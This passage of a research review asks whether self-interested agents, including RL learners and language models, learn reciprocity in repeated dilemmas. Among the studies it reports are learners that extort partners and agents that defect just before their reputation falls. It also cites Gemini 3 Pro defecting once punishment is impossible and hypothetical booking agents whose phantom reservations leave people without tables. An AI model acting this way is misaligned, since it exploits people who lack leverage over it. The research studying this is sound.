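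Weis and colleagues tried two learning algorithms. A2C, a standard method, adjusts the network to raise the agent's own reward and treats the partner as part of the environment. Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), which they developed, trains a network to predict moves and payoffs, uses it to simulate the next 15 rounds, and shifts the agent's choices towards moves that lead to higher simulated payoffs. Neither algorithm includes a reward for cooperating.

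With both algorithms, the learners came to cooperate with each other. Weis and colleagues plot cooperation rates during training, averaged over ten runs, but do not state final percentages. They also ran two controls.

| Training partners | Does the learner know which kind of partner it has? | Outcome between learners |
|---|---|---|
| Learners and random strategies | No | Cooperation |
| Learners and random strategies | Yes | Mutual defection |
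| Another learner only | No random strategies to tell apart | Mutual defection |

Surprisingly, extra information about the partner made cooperation collapse (middle row). This is probably because a learner with this information doesn't need to work out its partner's strategy from the partner's moves, so it has less reason to learn to respond to them. Learners then have no reason to cooperate, because their partners don't respond to what they do.

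### From adaptation to cooperation

Weis and colleagues explain the result as a sequence of four steps and tested the first three separately.

A PPI agent trained only against random strategies learned to identify its partner's strategy during a game and switch to the best reply.

They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. Because the frozen agent always adapted to its partner, the new one learned to extort it, taking the larger share of the payoffs. The extortioner averaged about 0.9 per round with PPI and 1.25 with A2C. Only the A2C extortioner earned more than the 1 per round that mutual cooperation would have brought.

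In the next experiment, two extortioners trained against each other. Fixed extortion strategies end up defecting when they meet, but these agents kept adapting. Each agent's extortion made the other more cooperative during the game, and updates to their weights reinforced the shift.

In a mixed pool, learners train against both random strategies and other learners. The random strategies keep them adaptable, so they can extort each other, and this mutual extortion pushes them towards cooperation.

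The third step is less secure than the others. In five runs with A2C, pairs of extortioners at first moved towards cooperation, but some could later fall back into mutual defection. Weis and colleagues attribute these reversals to unstable training.

Each agent learns to cooperate because the other is trying to exploit it, not because it comes to value its partner's payoff. Early in training in the mixed pool, the learners began each game by trying to extort their partner. They also defected at a high rate against random strategies that did not behave like tit for tat.

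### What the designers supplied

Weis and colleagues removed the hand-built model of the partner's learning, but their setup still supplies several conditions that favour cooperation. They chose the random strategies, decided how often learners would meet them, and hid each partner's identity. They gave both sides equal power and 100 rounds together. They also first trained the PPI network on 200,000 games between random strategies, and searched for the best training settings for A2C.

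The game's fixed length also matters, because the learners see the whole history and could in principle count the rounds. Knowing which round was the last would undermine their cooperation. Weis and colleagues say that 100 rounds is long enough for networks this small to behave as if the game had no end. A more capable learner might notice the end, so the cooperation may depend partly on the learners' limits, as it did in Neyman's work on players with limited memory.

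Other recent methods also depend on what their designers build in. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) gives the agent a model of its opponent and uses learned cooperative and adversarial strategies to induce cooperation, though it doesn't change the agents' rewards or let them choose their partners.

### Learning to manage a reputation

In many real settings an agent seldom meets the same partner twice, so the benefit of helping has to come through reputation. This kind of reciprocity is harder to learn. If A helps B, B may speak well of A, which may lead C to help A much later. That may change C's own reputation, with further effects across the population. An algorithm that only observes its rewards has trouble tracing any of these effects back to the original act.

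*The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to trace how an agent's behaviour affects its payoff through its reputation. In the paper's main game, agents meet in pairs, and one of them, the donor, decides how much to give. A full gift usually lowers the donor's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 10. The recipient then gives the donor a public rating. The method calculates how a small change in the learner's behaviour would alter its ratings, how those ratings would alter what others do, and how this would affect the learner's total payoff. The learner then adjusts both how it gives and how it rates others to maximize only its own payoff, with no bonus for cooperating or being well regarded.

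This calculation depends on how the learner's partners respond to ratings. The learner estimates this by fitting a private model of each partner's behaviour to their public gifts and ratings, without access to their code.

In the main test the learner had two partners. One gave more when both it and the recipient had good ratings, and the other never gave anything. To do well, the learner had to discriminate in both its giving and its ratings. It learned to do so in all 20 runs and reached 99 percent of the reference payoff for full cooperation. Three standard algorithms, DPG, DDPG and TD3, reached between 69 and 80 percent. None learned to discriminate in any of its ten runs, and each settled on nearly the same gift and the same rating for everyone.

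The method did less well in harder conditions. When each pair met only once per game in each role, so that reputation was the only link between encounters, the payoff fell to 80 percent of the reference and the learner gave everyone the same rating. Another test used partners who disapprove of anyone who helps a person in bad standing. The basic method learned to discriminate in one run out of three. After Lin and colleagues added a period of random exploration and made other changes, it did so in seven runs out of ten.

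The learner's partners had fixed strategies, and most of those strategies already rewarded good behaviour in some way. Lin and colleagues describe the method as a way to find the best reply to an established population, and they leave aside the case where everyone is learning at once. So the experiment doesn't address how reciprocity gets started. Lin and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Anastassacos and colleagues in which learners with public reputations did not learn to cooperate from scratch. Cooperation emerged only when the researchers added some agents with fixed strategies, or gave each learner a bonus for how well its strategy would do against a copy of itself.

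Even among partners that reward good behaviour, reciprocating was not always the best reply. Lin and colleagues also tried their method on a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Against two strict judges, the learner averaged 3.62 per round, more than the 3 from mutual cooperation. It cooperated enough to keep a good reputation and periodically defected against partners in good standing before its rating fell.

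### Systems that treat the world as fixed

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that greater capability is unlikely to remove these difficulties, though supporters of the general claim might expect it to. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, and their paper offers an argument rather than experimental results.

The usual way of building AI has been called "solipsistic" because it assumes that the world doesn't change in response to the system, that conditions after release will match those in training, and that other agents are patterns to predict. In the standard model of reinforcement learning, the rules that determine an action's consequences stay the same whatever strategy the agent adopts. This is no longer true once other agents adapt to that strategy.

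Trivedi and colleagues conclude that optimisation of this kind undermines itself, because the harder a system exploits a regularity in other people's behaviour, the more reason those people have to change it. The researchers imagine three AI reservation systems in San Francisco that learn to make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. Restaurants respond by overbooking. Although every system has done its own task well, the evening ends with empty tables in fully booked restaurants and hundreds of people unable to eat out. More capable systems could make this worse, because they find more to exploit and provoke sharper reactions.

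Trivedi and colleagues argue that even a smarter system could not be relied on to predict how others will adapt, because the release of a powerful system creates situations with no precedent, people who know they are being predicted may change their behaviour, and there are too many possible combinations of responses to model. They add that even perfect predictions would not give a system the right to impose an outcome on people who had no say in it.

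The points about prediction show that a capable system would make mistakes, but it might make fewer than a less capable one and could correct them as it went. The point about legitimacy explains why people should object to such a system, but doesn't give the system a reason to care. The argument is more convincing as a claim about training. A system that has only faced fixed tasks has had no chance to learn how its conduct changes what others do, and becoming skilled at those tasks doesn't teach it this. The experiments by Weis and colleagues fit this narrower claim. A2C treats a learner's partner as part of the environment, yet learners using it cooperated when they trained among varied partners and defected when they did not.

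Trivedi and colleagues also consider the objection that competition will eliminate uncooperative systems. They accept that selection can favour cooperation when agents meet repeatedly, can identify each other, and can punish cheats before they do too much damage. But AI systems often deal with people anonymously or through intermediaries, and their owners can retrain them or release them under another name. Trivedi and colleagues use "cooperation" to mean the process by which a society reaches good arrangements, which is broader than returning favours. They therefore count Bertrand and colleagues' Q-learners, which cooperate with each other, as an example of a bad outcome.

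### Whether this counts as derivation

Weis and colleagues' learners sought their own reward in the same game in every condition, but whether they ended up cooperating or defecting depended on which partners they had met in training and what they knew about them. This suggests that self-interest alone does not lead to reciprocity.

The varied partners seem only to have supplied the beliefs that any argument for reciprocity needs. An agent has to expect its partner to respond to what it does, and experience is a good source of that expectation. The result is therefore a learned version of the claim that reciprocity is the best reply given certain beliefs. But a learner with a different history would learn to defect, and its beliefs would fit its experience equally well.

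The failures of simple learners are also limited evidence against the general claim. A learner that ends up defecting does so without evaluating reciprocity, and it has usually never met a partner that would have rewarded it. An agent that could reason about the whole game might see that both sides would gain by switching to cooperation together, and might risk a point to find out whether its partner would follow. These experiments therefore count against the idea that an agent will arrive at reciprocity just by pursuing reward hard enough, but they don't rule out that a sufficiently intelligent agent would reach it by reasoning.

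When the learners reciprocated, they did so selectively. They defected against partners that did not respond to how they were treated, and exploited partners that responded too late. This fits the view that a self-interested agent cooperates only to the extent that its partner has leverage over it. But neither Weis and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues tested a partner that notices how the agent treats it and responds, but is too weak for its response to matter. Humans could be in that position with a very capable AI.

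## What language models do in repeated dilemmas

Unlike reinforcement learners that start from random behaviour, language models first learn to predict an enormous amount of human writing, which includes accounts of tit for tat and Axelrod's tournaments, textbook proofs about repeated games and many stories of people repaying favours. Developers then train the models further, often rewarding answers that sound fair and considerate.

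A language model that returns cooperation may have worked out that reciprocity benefits it in the game it is playing. But it may instead be repeating a strategy from its training data, or training may have given it something like a preference for fairness. Only the first explanation would support the claim that rational agents derive reciprocity for themselves. The model's written reasoning doesn't show which explanation is correct, because a model trained on the textbook argument for reciprocity can reproduce it.

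The explanations predict different behaviour when the game changes. An agent that calculates should stop cooperating when cooperation no longer benefits it, whereas an agent that copies may continue. So the most useful experiments change the game and keep the model the same.

### Similar skill, different cooperation

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games, totalling 826,990 decisions. The games included auctions, guessing contests, bargaining and ten cooperation dilemmas. The main prisoner's dilemma lasted ten rounds, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompts gave the number of rounds and labelled the moves with arbitrary letters.

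The models were about equally good at coordinating and thinking several steps ahead, and about equally competitive in auctions. But their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6.

Affonso also used a reciprocity index to measure how much each model's cooperation depended on its partner's. The index is the percentage of rounds in which a model cooperates after its partner cooperates, minus the percentage in which it cooperates after its partner defects. Tit for tat would score 100, and a strategy that ignores its partner would score about zero.

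| Model | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection | Reciprocity index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 88.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | 83.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.8% | 4.8% | 60.0 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 67.2% | 18.3% | 48.9 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | −7.9 |

These comparisons are rough. Nine of the larger models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, played only against fixed strategies such as tit for tat, once in each combination of game and opponent. The other sixteen also played each other, five times per combination. Some of the difference between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Nano may therefore come from the different opponents they faced.

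Affonso's explanation is that all the models learn strategy from similar text, while each developer's later training determines how cooperative they are. This is plausible, though the study only observed finished models and could not vary their training. The explanation counts against the idea that strategic skill is enough to produce reciprocity, since models with similar skill should then cooperate at similar rates. But it doesn't show that the uncooperative models reason badly. In a game with a known last round, backward induction leads to constant defection, while a little doubt about the partner can justify cooperating until near the end. Two equally good reasoners could therefore behave differently because training gave them different expectations about their partners.

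Cooperation rates also changed considerably between model generations. Google's rose from 8.3 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 28.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 56.8 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. Affonso reports the opposite trend at OpenAI, from 50.3 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano. Size may explain much of that fall, because GPT-5 Nano is a very small model and the larger, newer GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 percent of the time.

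Affonso calls the developer the best predictor of cooperation. This seems to be mostly due to Anthropic, whose four larger models all had cooperation rates between 69 and 71.5 percent. The ranges for OpenAI's and Google's models are wide and almost the same.

### What happens in the last round

The last round helps show whether a model's cooperation is calculated, because the partner can no longer respond. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54.1 percent of ninth rounds and in none of the tenth rounds. GPT-4.1's cooperation rate fell from 47.1 to 1.5 percent, while Claude Opus 4.6's hardly changed, going from 55.6 to 56.9 percent. In comparable experiments, people usually cooperate in 10 to 20 percent of last rounds.

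Anthropic's larger models also cooperated in every round with a program that always cooperates. This earned them 30 points over ten rounds, while defecting every time would have earned 50. They had no way to determine at the start whether the program would retaliate, but it could not retaliate after the last round.

Affonso suggests that these models value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that they may just not be inclined to apply backward induction. Either way, their reciprocity does not seem to come from calculating their own payoff, whereas Gemini 3 Pro's does. Gemini 3 Pro behaves much like the selfish player in the model by Kreps and colleagues, who imitates tit for tat as long as that is useful. It is therefore the language model that best fits the claim that reciprocity can be derived, and also the one that defects once its partner can no longer punish it.

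### One meeting or many

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined what gets language models to cooperate when they are told to maximize their own points. Six models played four dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game, in which each player can pay into a pool that benefits everyone. When the models played a single round, the newer ones (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-30B) defected almost every time. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

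The researchers then added arrangements that can make cooperation pay:

- **Repetition:** the same players meet again with a probability of 80 percent after each round.
- **Reputation:** partners change, but each player sees its new partner's record. A fuller version adds the records of that partner's former partners.
- **Mediation:** players can let a third party move for them, knowing how it will treat those who delegate and those who don't.
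- **Contracts:** players can agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

Players proposed and voted on the mediators and contracts themselves. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result of a simulation in which the higher-scoring models became more common.

| Arrangement | Six models equally common | After selection |
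|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, all these arrangements can sustain full cooperation. Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that contracts may do best because they make the changed incentives explicit, whereas agents have to interpret a reputation. That would also explain why the fuller record made things worse.

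The newer models defected in single rounds and often cooperated when they expected to meet the other player again, as a self-interested agent would. Their written reasoning also mostly cited their own payoff. But game theory textbooks recommend the same pattern, so the models may have learned it from training text rather than derived it themselves.

Changing the chance of another round could have helped separate the two explanations. Tewolde and colleagues tried 70, 80 and 90 percent in the prisoner's dilemma and found no difference under repetition. But with their payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the threshold for both permanent retaliation and tit for tat is 1/2. All three values are above that, so a calculating agent would not have changed its behaviour either. Under reputation, cooperation rose as the chance of another round fell, the opposite of what a calculating agent would do.

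GPT-5.2 also reciprocates with people. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) reports an experiment in which 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas against either GPT-5.2 or each other, with an 80 percent chance of another round. Tit for tat best described GPT-5.2's play in every version of the experiment. The model usually cooperated in the first round and rarely defected first, but it punished defections for longer than people did.

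When they could chat before every round, an estimated 40 percent of the people playing GPT-5.2 cooperated unconditionally. With the payoffs used (37, 30, 17 and 0), always defecting scores 35 points more than always cooperating against an unconditional cooperator, but 45 points less against someone who never forgives. If everyone else was unforgiving, constant defection would raise a player's expected score only if more than 56 percent of people cooperated unconditionally. The estimated share was lower, so GPT-5.2's restraint is as consistent with selfish calculation as with habit.

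### Telling a model how similar its partner is

According to superrationality, agents that reason alike should cooperate in a single encounter. To test whether language models do this, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, 2026) told them how similar their partner was, on a scale from 0 to 100 percent.

Six of the nine models always defected at 0 percent similarity and always cooperated at 100 percent: Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B. They reached full cooperation between 60 and 80 percent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, often reasoning that it had no control over a separate player's choice, as causal decision theory holds. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80 percent and not at all at 100 percent. GPT-4o sometimes cooperated and sometimes defected at every level.

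Kundu and colleagues propose a rule that captures much of this behaviour. If both players are cooperating and the agent considers defecting, its partner would also switch with probability *b* and would otherwise keep cooperating. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting is worth *b* + 5(1 − *b*) = 5 − 4*b*, which is less than the 3 from cooperating when *b* is above 1/2. The earlier threshold was higher, at 5/7, because that calculation assumed that a partner who didn't match a cooperating agent would exploit it, whereas under this rule the partner keeps cooperating.

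When the researchers changed the payoffs, the models mostly responded as the rule predicts, and they matched its predictions more closely when they reasoned for longer. This is some of the better evidence that language models calculate instead of just repeating a familiar answer.

However, for some models, the mere mention of similarity seems to work partly as a cue to cooperate. In one condition, the models were told that the similarity score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which reveal nothing about how a partner reasons. Of the five models tested, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B mostly ignored such scores, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100 percent. The other three, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 27B, also cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable.

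Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, which found that more capable models had more favourable attitudes to evidential decision theory. This slightly supports the view that intelligent agents will cooperate with their own kind. But the models' training data also includes work by philosophers who defend the theory, which may explain the attitude, and a model that favours the theory may not follow it when playing a game.

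### Longer memories

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *The Memory Curse* that longer recall often reduced cooperation, even though it gives an agent more options without taking any away. Tit for tat, for example, needs only the previous round, so an agent that can see 80 rounds could still play it by ignoring the other 79.

Copies of the same model played one another in four games: the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game and the traveler's dilemma, in which players gain by slightly undercutting each other's claims. Each round had a 99 percent chance of being followed by another, up to a limit of 500 rounds. The models were shown between 0 and 80 past rounds. The seven models were OpenAI's GPT-OSS in two sizes (20B and 120B), Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-4-Scout-17B, Google's Gemma-3-12B, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and Mistral-7B.

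Once the models could see a few past rounds, cooperation declined as they could see more in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the other ten, it stayed at about 95 percent or more. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1 percent of the time when it could see two rounds and 20.6 percent when it could see 80. In the trust game, Gemma-3-12B's cooperation rate fell from 51.2 to 9.5 percent.

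Liu and colleagues think that one stray defection provokes retaliation, and that models defect more because both remain visible in the record. To test this, they replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds in the trust game with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation largely recovered even though the prompt was as long as before, so the models were reacting to the content of the history rather than its length. Two tit-for-tat players can also get stuck retaliating after a mistake, but the length of the record doesn't affect how they play.

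The prisoner's dilemma was the least affected game. Five of the seven models cooperated in practically every round as long as they had access to at least one past round. One of the five, GPT-OSS-120B, cooperated only 4 percent of the time in the public goods game with access to 80 past rounds. The public goods game had three players, which makes cooperation harder to sustain, but the fame of the prisoner's dilemma may also explain some of the difference. Tewolde and colleagues, whose models also did best in the prisoner's dilemma, suspect that it may be overrepresented in training text.

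Players that cannot see each other's past moves have no instrumental reason to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Under this condition, Gemma-3-12B cooperated only 2.7 percent of the time, but Mistral-7B did so 81.7 percent of the time. The models may not have accounted for the fact that their partner could not see past moves either. Even so, much of Mistral-7B's cooperation probably came from a default tendency to cooperate.

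### Whether more reasoning helps

If reasoning leads to reciprocity, models should cooperate more when they reason more, at least where reciprocity benefits them. The evidence for this is weak and varies with the length of the game.

In single-round games, Tewolde and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash defected whether reasoning was on or off, so reasoning had little room to lower its cooperation. They cite a 2025 study by Li and Shirado in which models built for stronger reasoning cooperated less in social dilemmas. In the similarity experiments, by contrast, more reasoning moved models towards the calculated answer, which is to cooperate when similarity is high enough.

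For games with a known end, Affonso's data allow three comparisons of cooperation with and without reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8 percent of the time without extended reasoning and 39.3 percent with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5 percent of the time without it and 26.5 percent with it. DeepSeek's ordinary model V3 cooperated 31.0 percent of the time and its reasoning model R1 36.6 percent, but these are separate models that may differ in other ways. Reasoning improved strategic depth in all three cases, so the models seem to have thought further ahead without becoming much more or less cooperative.

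*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, reports that reasoning models tended to free-ride on the contributions of others in repeated public goods games.

Reasoning should be most likely to support cooperation in open-ended games, where cooperating can be the selfish choice in every round. Yet in Tewolde and colleagues' repeated games, Gemini 3 Flash scored about the same with reasoning (0.63) as without it (0.65). Liu and colleagues found that cooperation declined when models could see more past rounds, and that asking them to write out their reasoning often made this decline worse. In the most extreme case, with 80 rounds visible, Llama-3.3-70B always cooperated when it gave only its move, but cooperated 6.9 percent of the time when it reasoned first. The written reasoning often listed past defections, which may have made retaliation easier to justify.

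The content of a model's reasoning seems to matter more than the amount. Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about long-term consequences, taken only from the public goods game. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation in the trust game rose from 34.8 to 100 percent, and it also rose sharply in the other games. The examples were selected for their style of reasoning, but 98 percent of them ended in cooperation, so the model may partly have learned to cooperate regardless. Testing it against a constant defector would help distinguish these explanations, since a model that had learned to think ahead should stop cooperating.

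### A test that could separate calculation from imitation

A better test would use situations in which copied and calculated reciprocity lead to different moves. Suppose the model has instructions to care only about its own points and knows that its partner plays tit for tat. The payoffs below are 5, 3, 1 and 0 unless stated otherwise.

| Situation | Copied tit for tat | Calculated best reply |
|---|---|---|
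| δ = 0.9 | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| δ = 0.4 | Cooperate | Alternate, defecting first |
| δ = 0.6 | Cooperate | Alternate, defecting first |
| δ = 0.6, temptation cut from 5 to 4 | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| δ = 0.9, partner has just defected by mistake | Retaliate | Cooperate |
| Known last round, partner about to cooperate | Cooperate | Defect |
| Agent gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting, whatever its partner does | Cooperate | Defect |

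The last row removes the partner's leverage, which makes it the most important row for AI safety.

The games should also look unfamiliar. A model can recognise a prisoner's dilemma from the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 even when the moves have arbitrary names. Researchers could use different payoffs and describe the game as, say, two workshops sharing a kiln. They should tell the model how its partner plays, because almost any move is a best reply to some belief about the partner.

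A model that cooperates when defecting would earn more points may know this but value fairness more. Researchers could check by separately asking it which plan would earn the most. If it answers correctly and still cooperates, its cooperation comes from a preference rather than a reasoning error.

Existing studies cover parts of this test. Affonso's last-round results are consistent with calculation in Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4.1 but not in Claude Opus 4.6. Anwar and Georgalos cite earlier work in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 hardly responded to the chance of another round, which suggests imitation in those older models.

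Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number leaves every threshold unchanged, so it would not affect a model that only calculated its best reply. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that it nevertheless changed how much five commercial models cooperated, often in opposite directions, and that the effect depended on the language of the prompt. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) also found that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large were sensitive to the size of the payoffs.

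*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) compared play with fixed partners to play with partners that changed every round. Changing partners removes most of the reason to reciprocate. In an earlier experiment, people cooperated 56.1 percent of the time with fixed partners and 28.5 percent with changing ones. Qwen 2.5 7B always cooperated in both conditions, and Phi Mini MoE cooperated more with changing partners (50 percent) than with fixed ones (28 percent). This is weak evidence because the five models were small and the prompt told them to act like humans with a limited ability to calculate.

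One of Affonso's games could provide another test. It raises the temptation payoff from 5 to 7, so players who take turns exploiting each other average 3.5 points each per round, more than the 3 from mutual cooperation. Over ten rounds against tit for tat, a player who alternates between defecting and cooperating, starting with defection, and then defects in both of the last two rounds earns 36 points. A player who cooperates until the last round and then defects earns 34. Affonso's overall cooperation rates combine this game with nine others, but the full dataset is public, so anyone could check which plan each model followed.

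The largest gap concerns leverage, because none of these experiments changes only what the agent loses by retaliating, or removes that loss. Affonso's mildest prisoner's dilemma reduces the loss by raising the payoff for mutual defection from 1 to 2, but it also cuts the temptation payoff from 5 to 4. Another limitation is that the newest models tested date from the first half of 2026, and Affonso's results show how much cooperation can change from one generation of models to the next.

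A model that passed the whole test would show that it can calculate when reciprocity is to its advantage, but it could have learned how to do so from human writing. To find out whether a model would arrive at reciprocity without that help, developers would have to train one on text without game theory or stories of repaid favours. Removing these would probably leave little writing about people.
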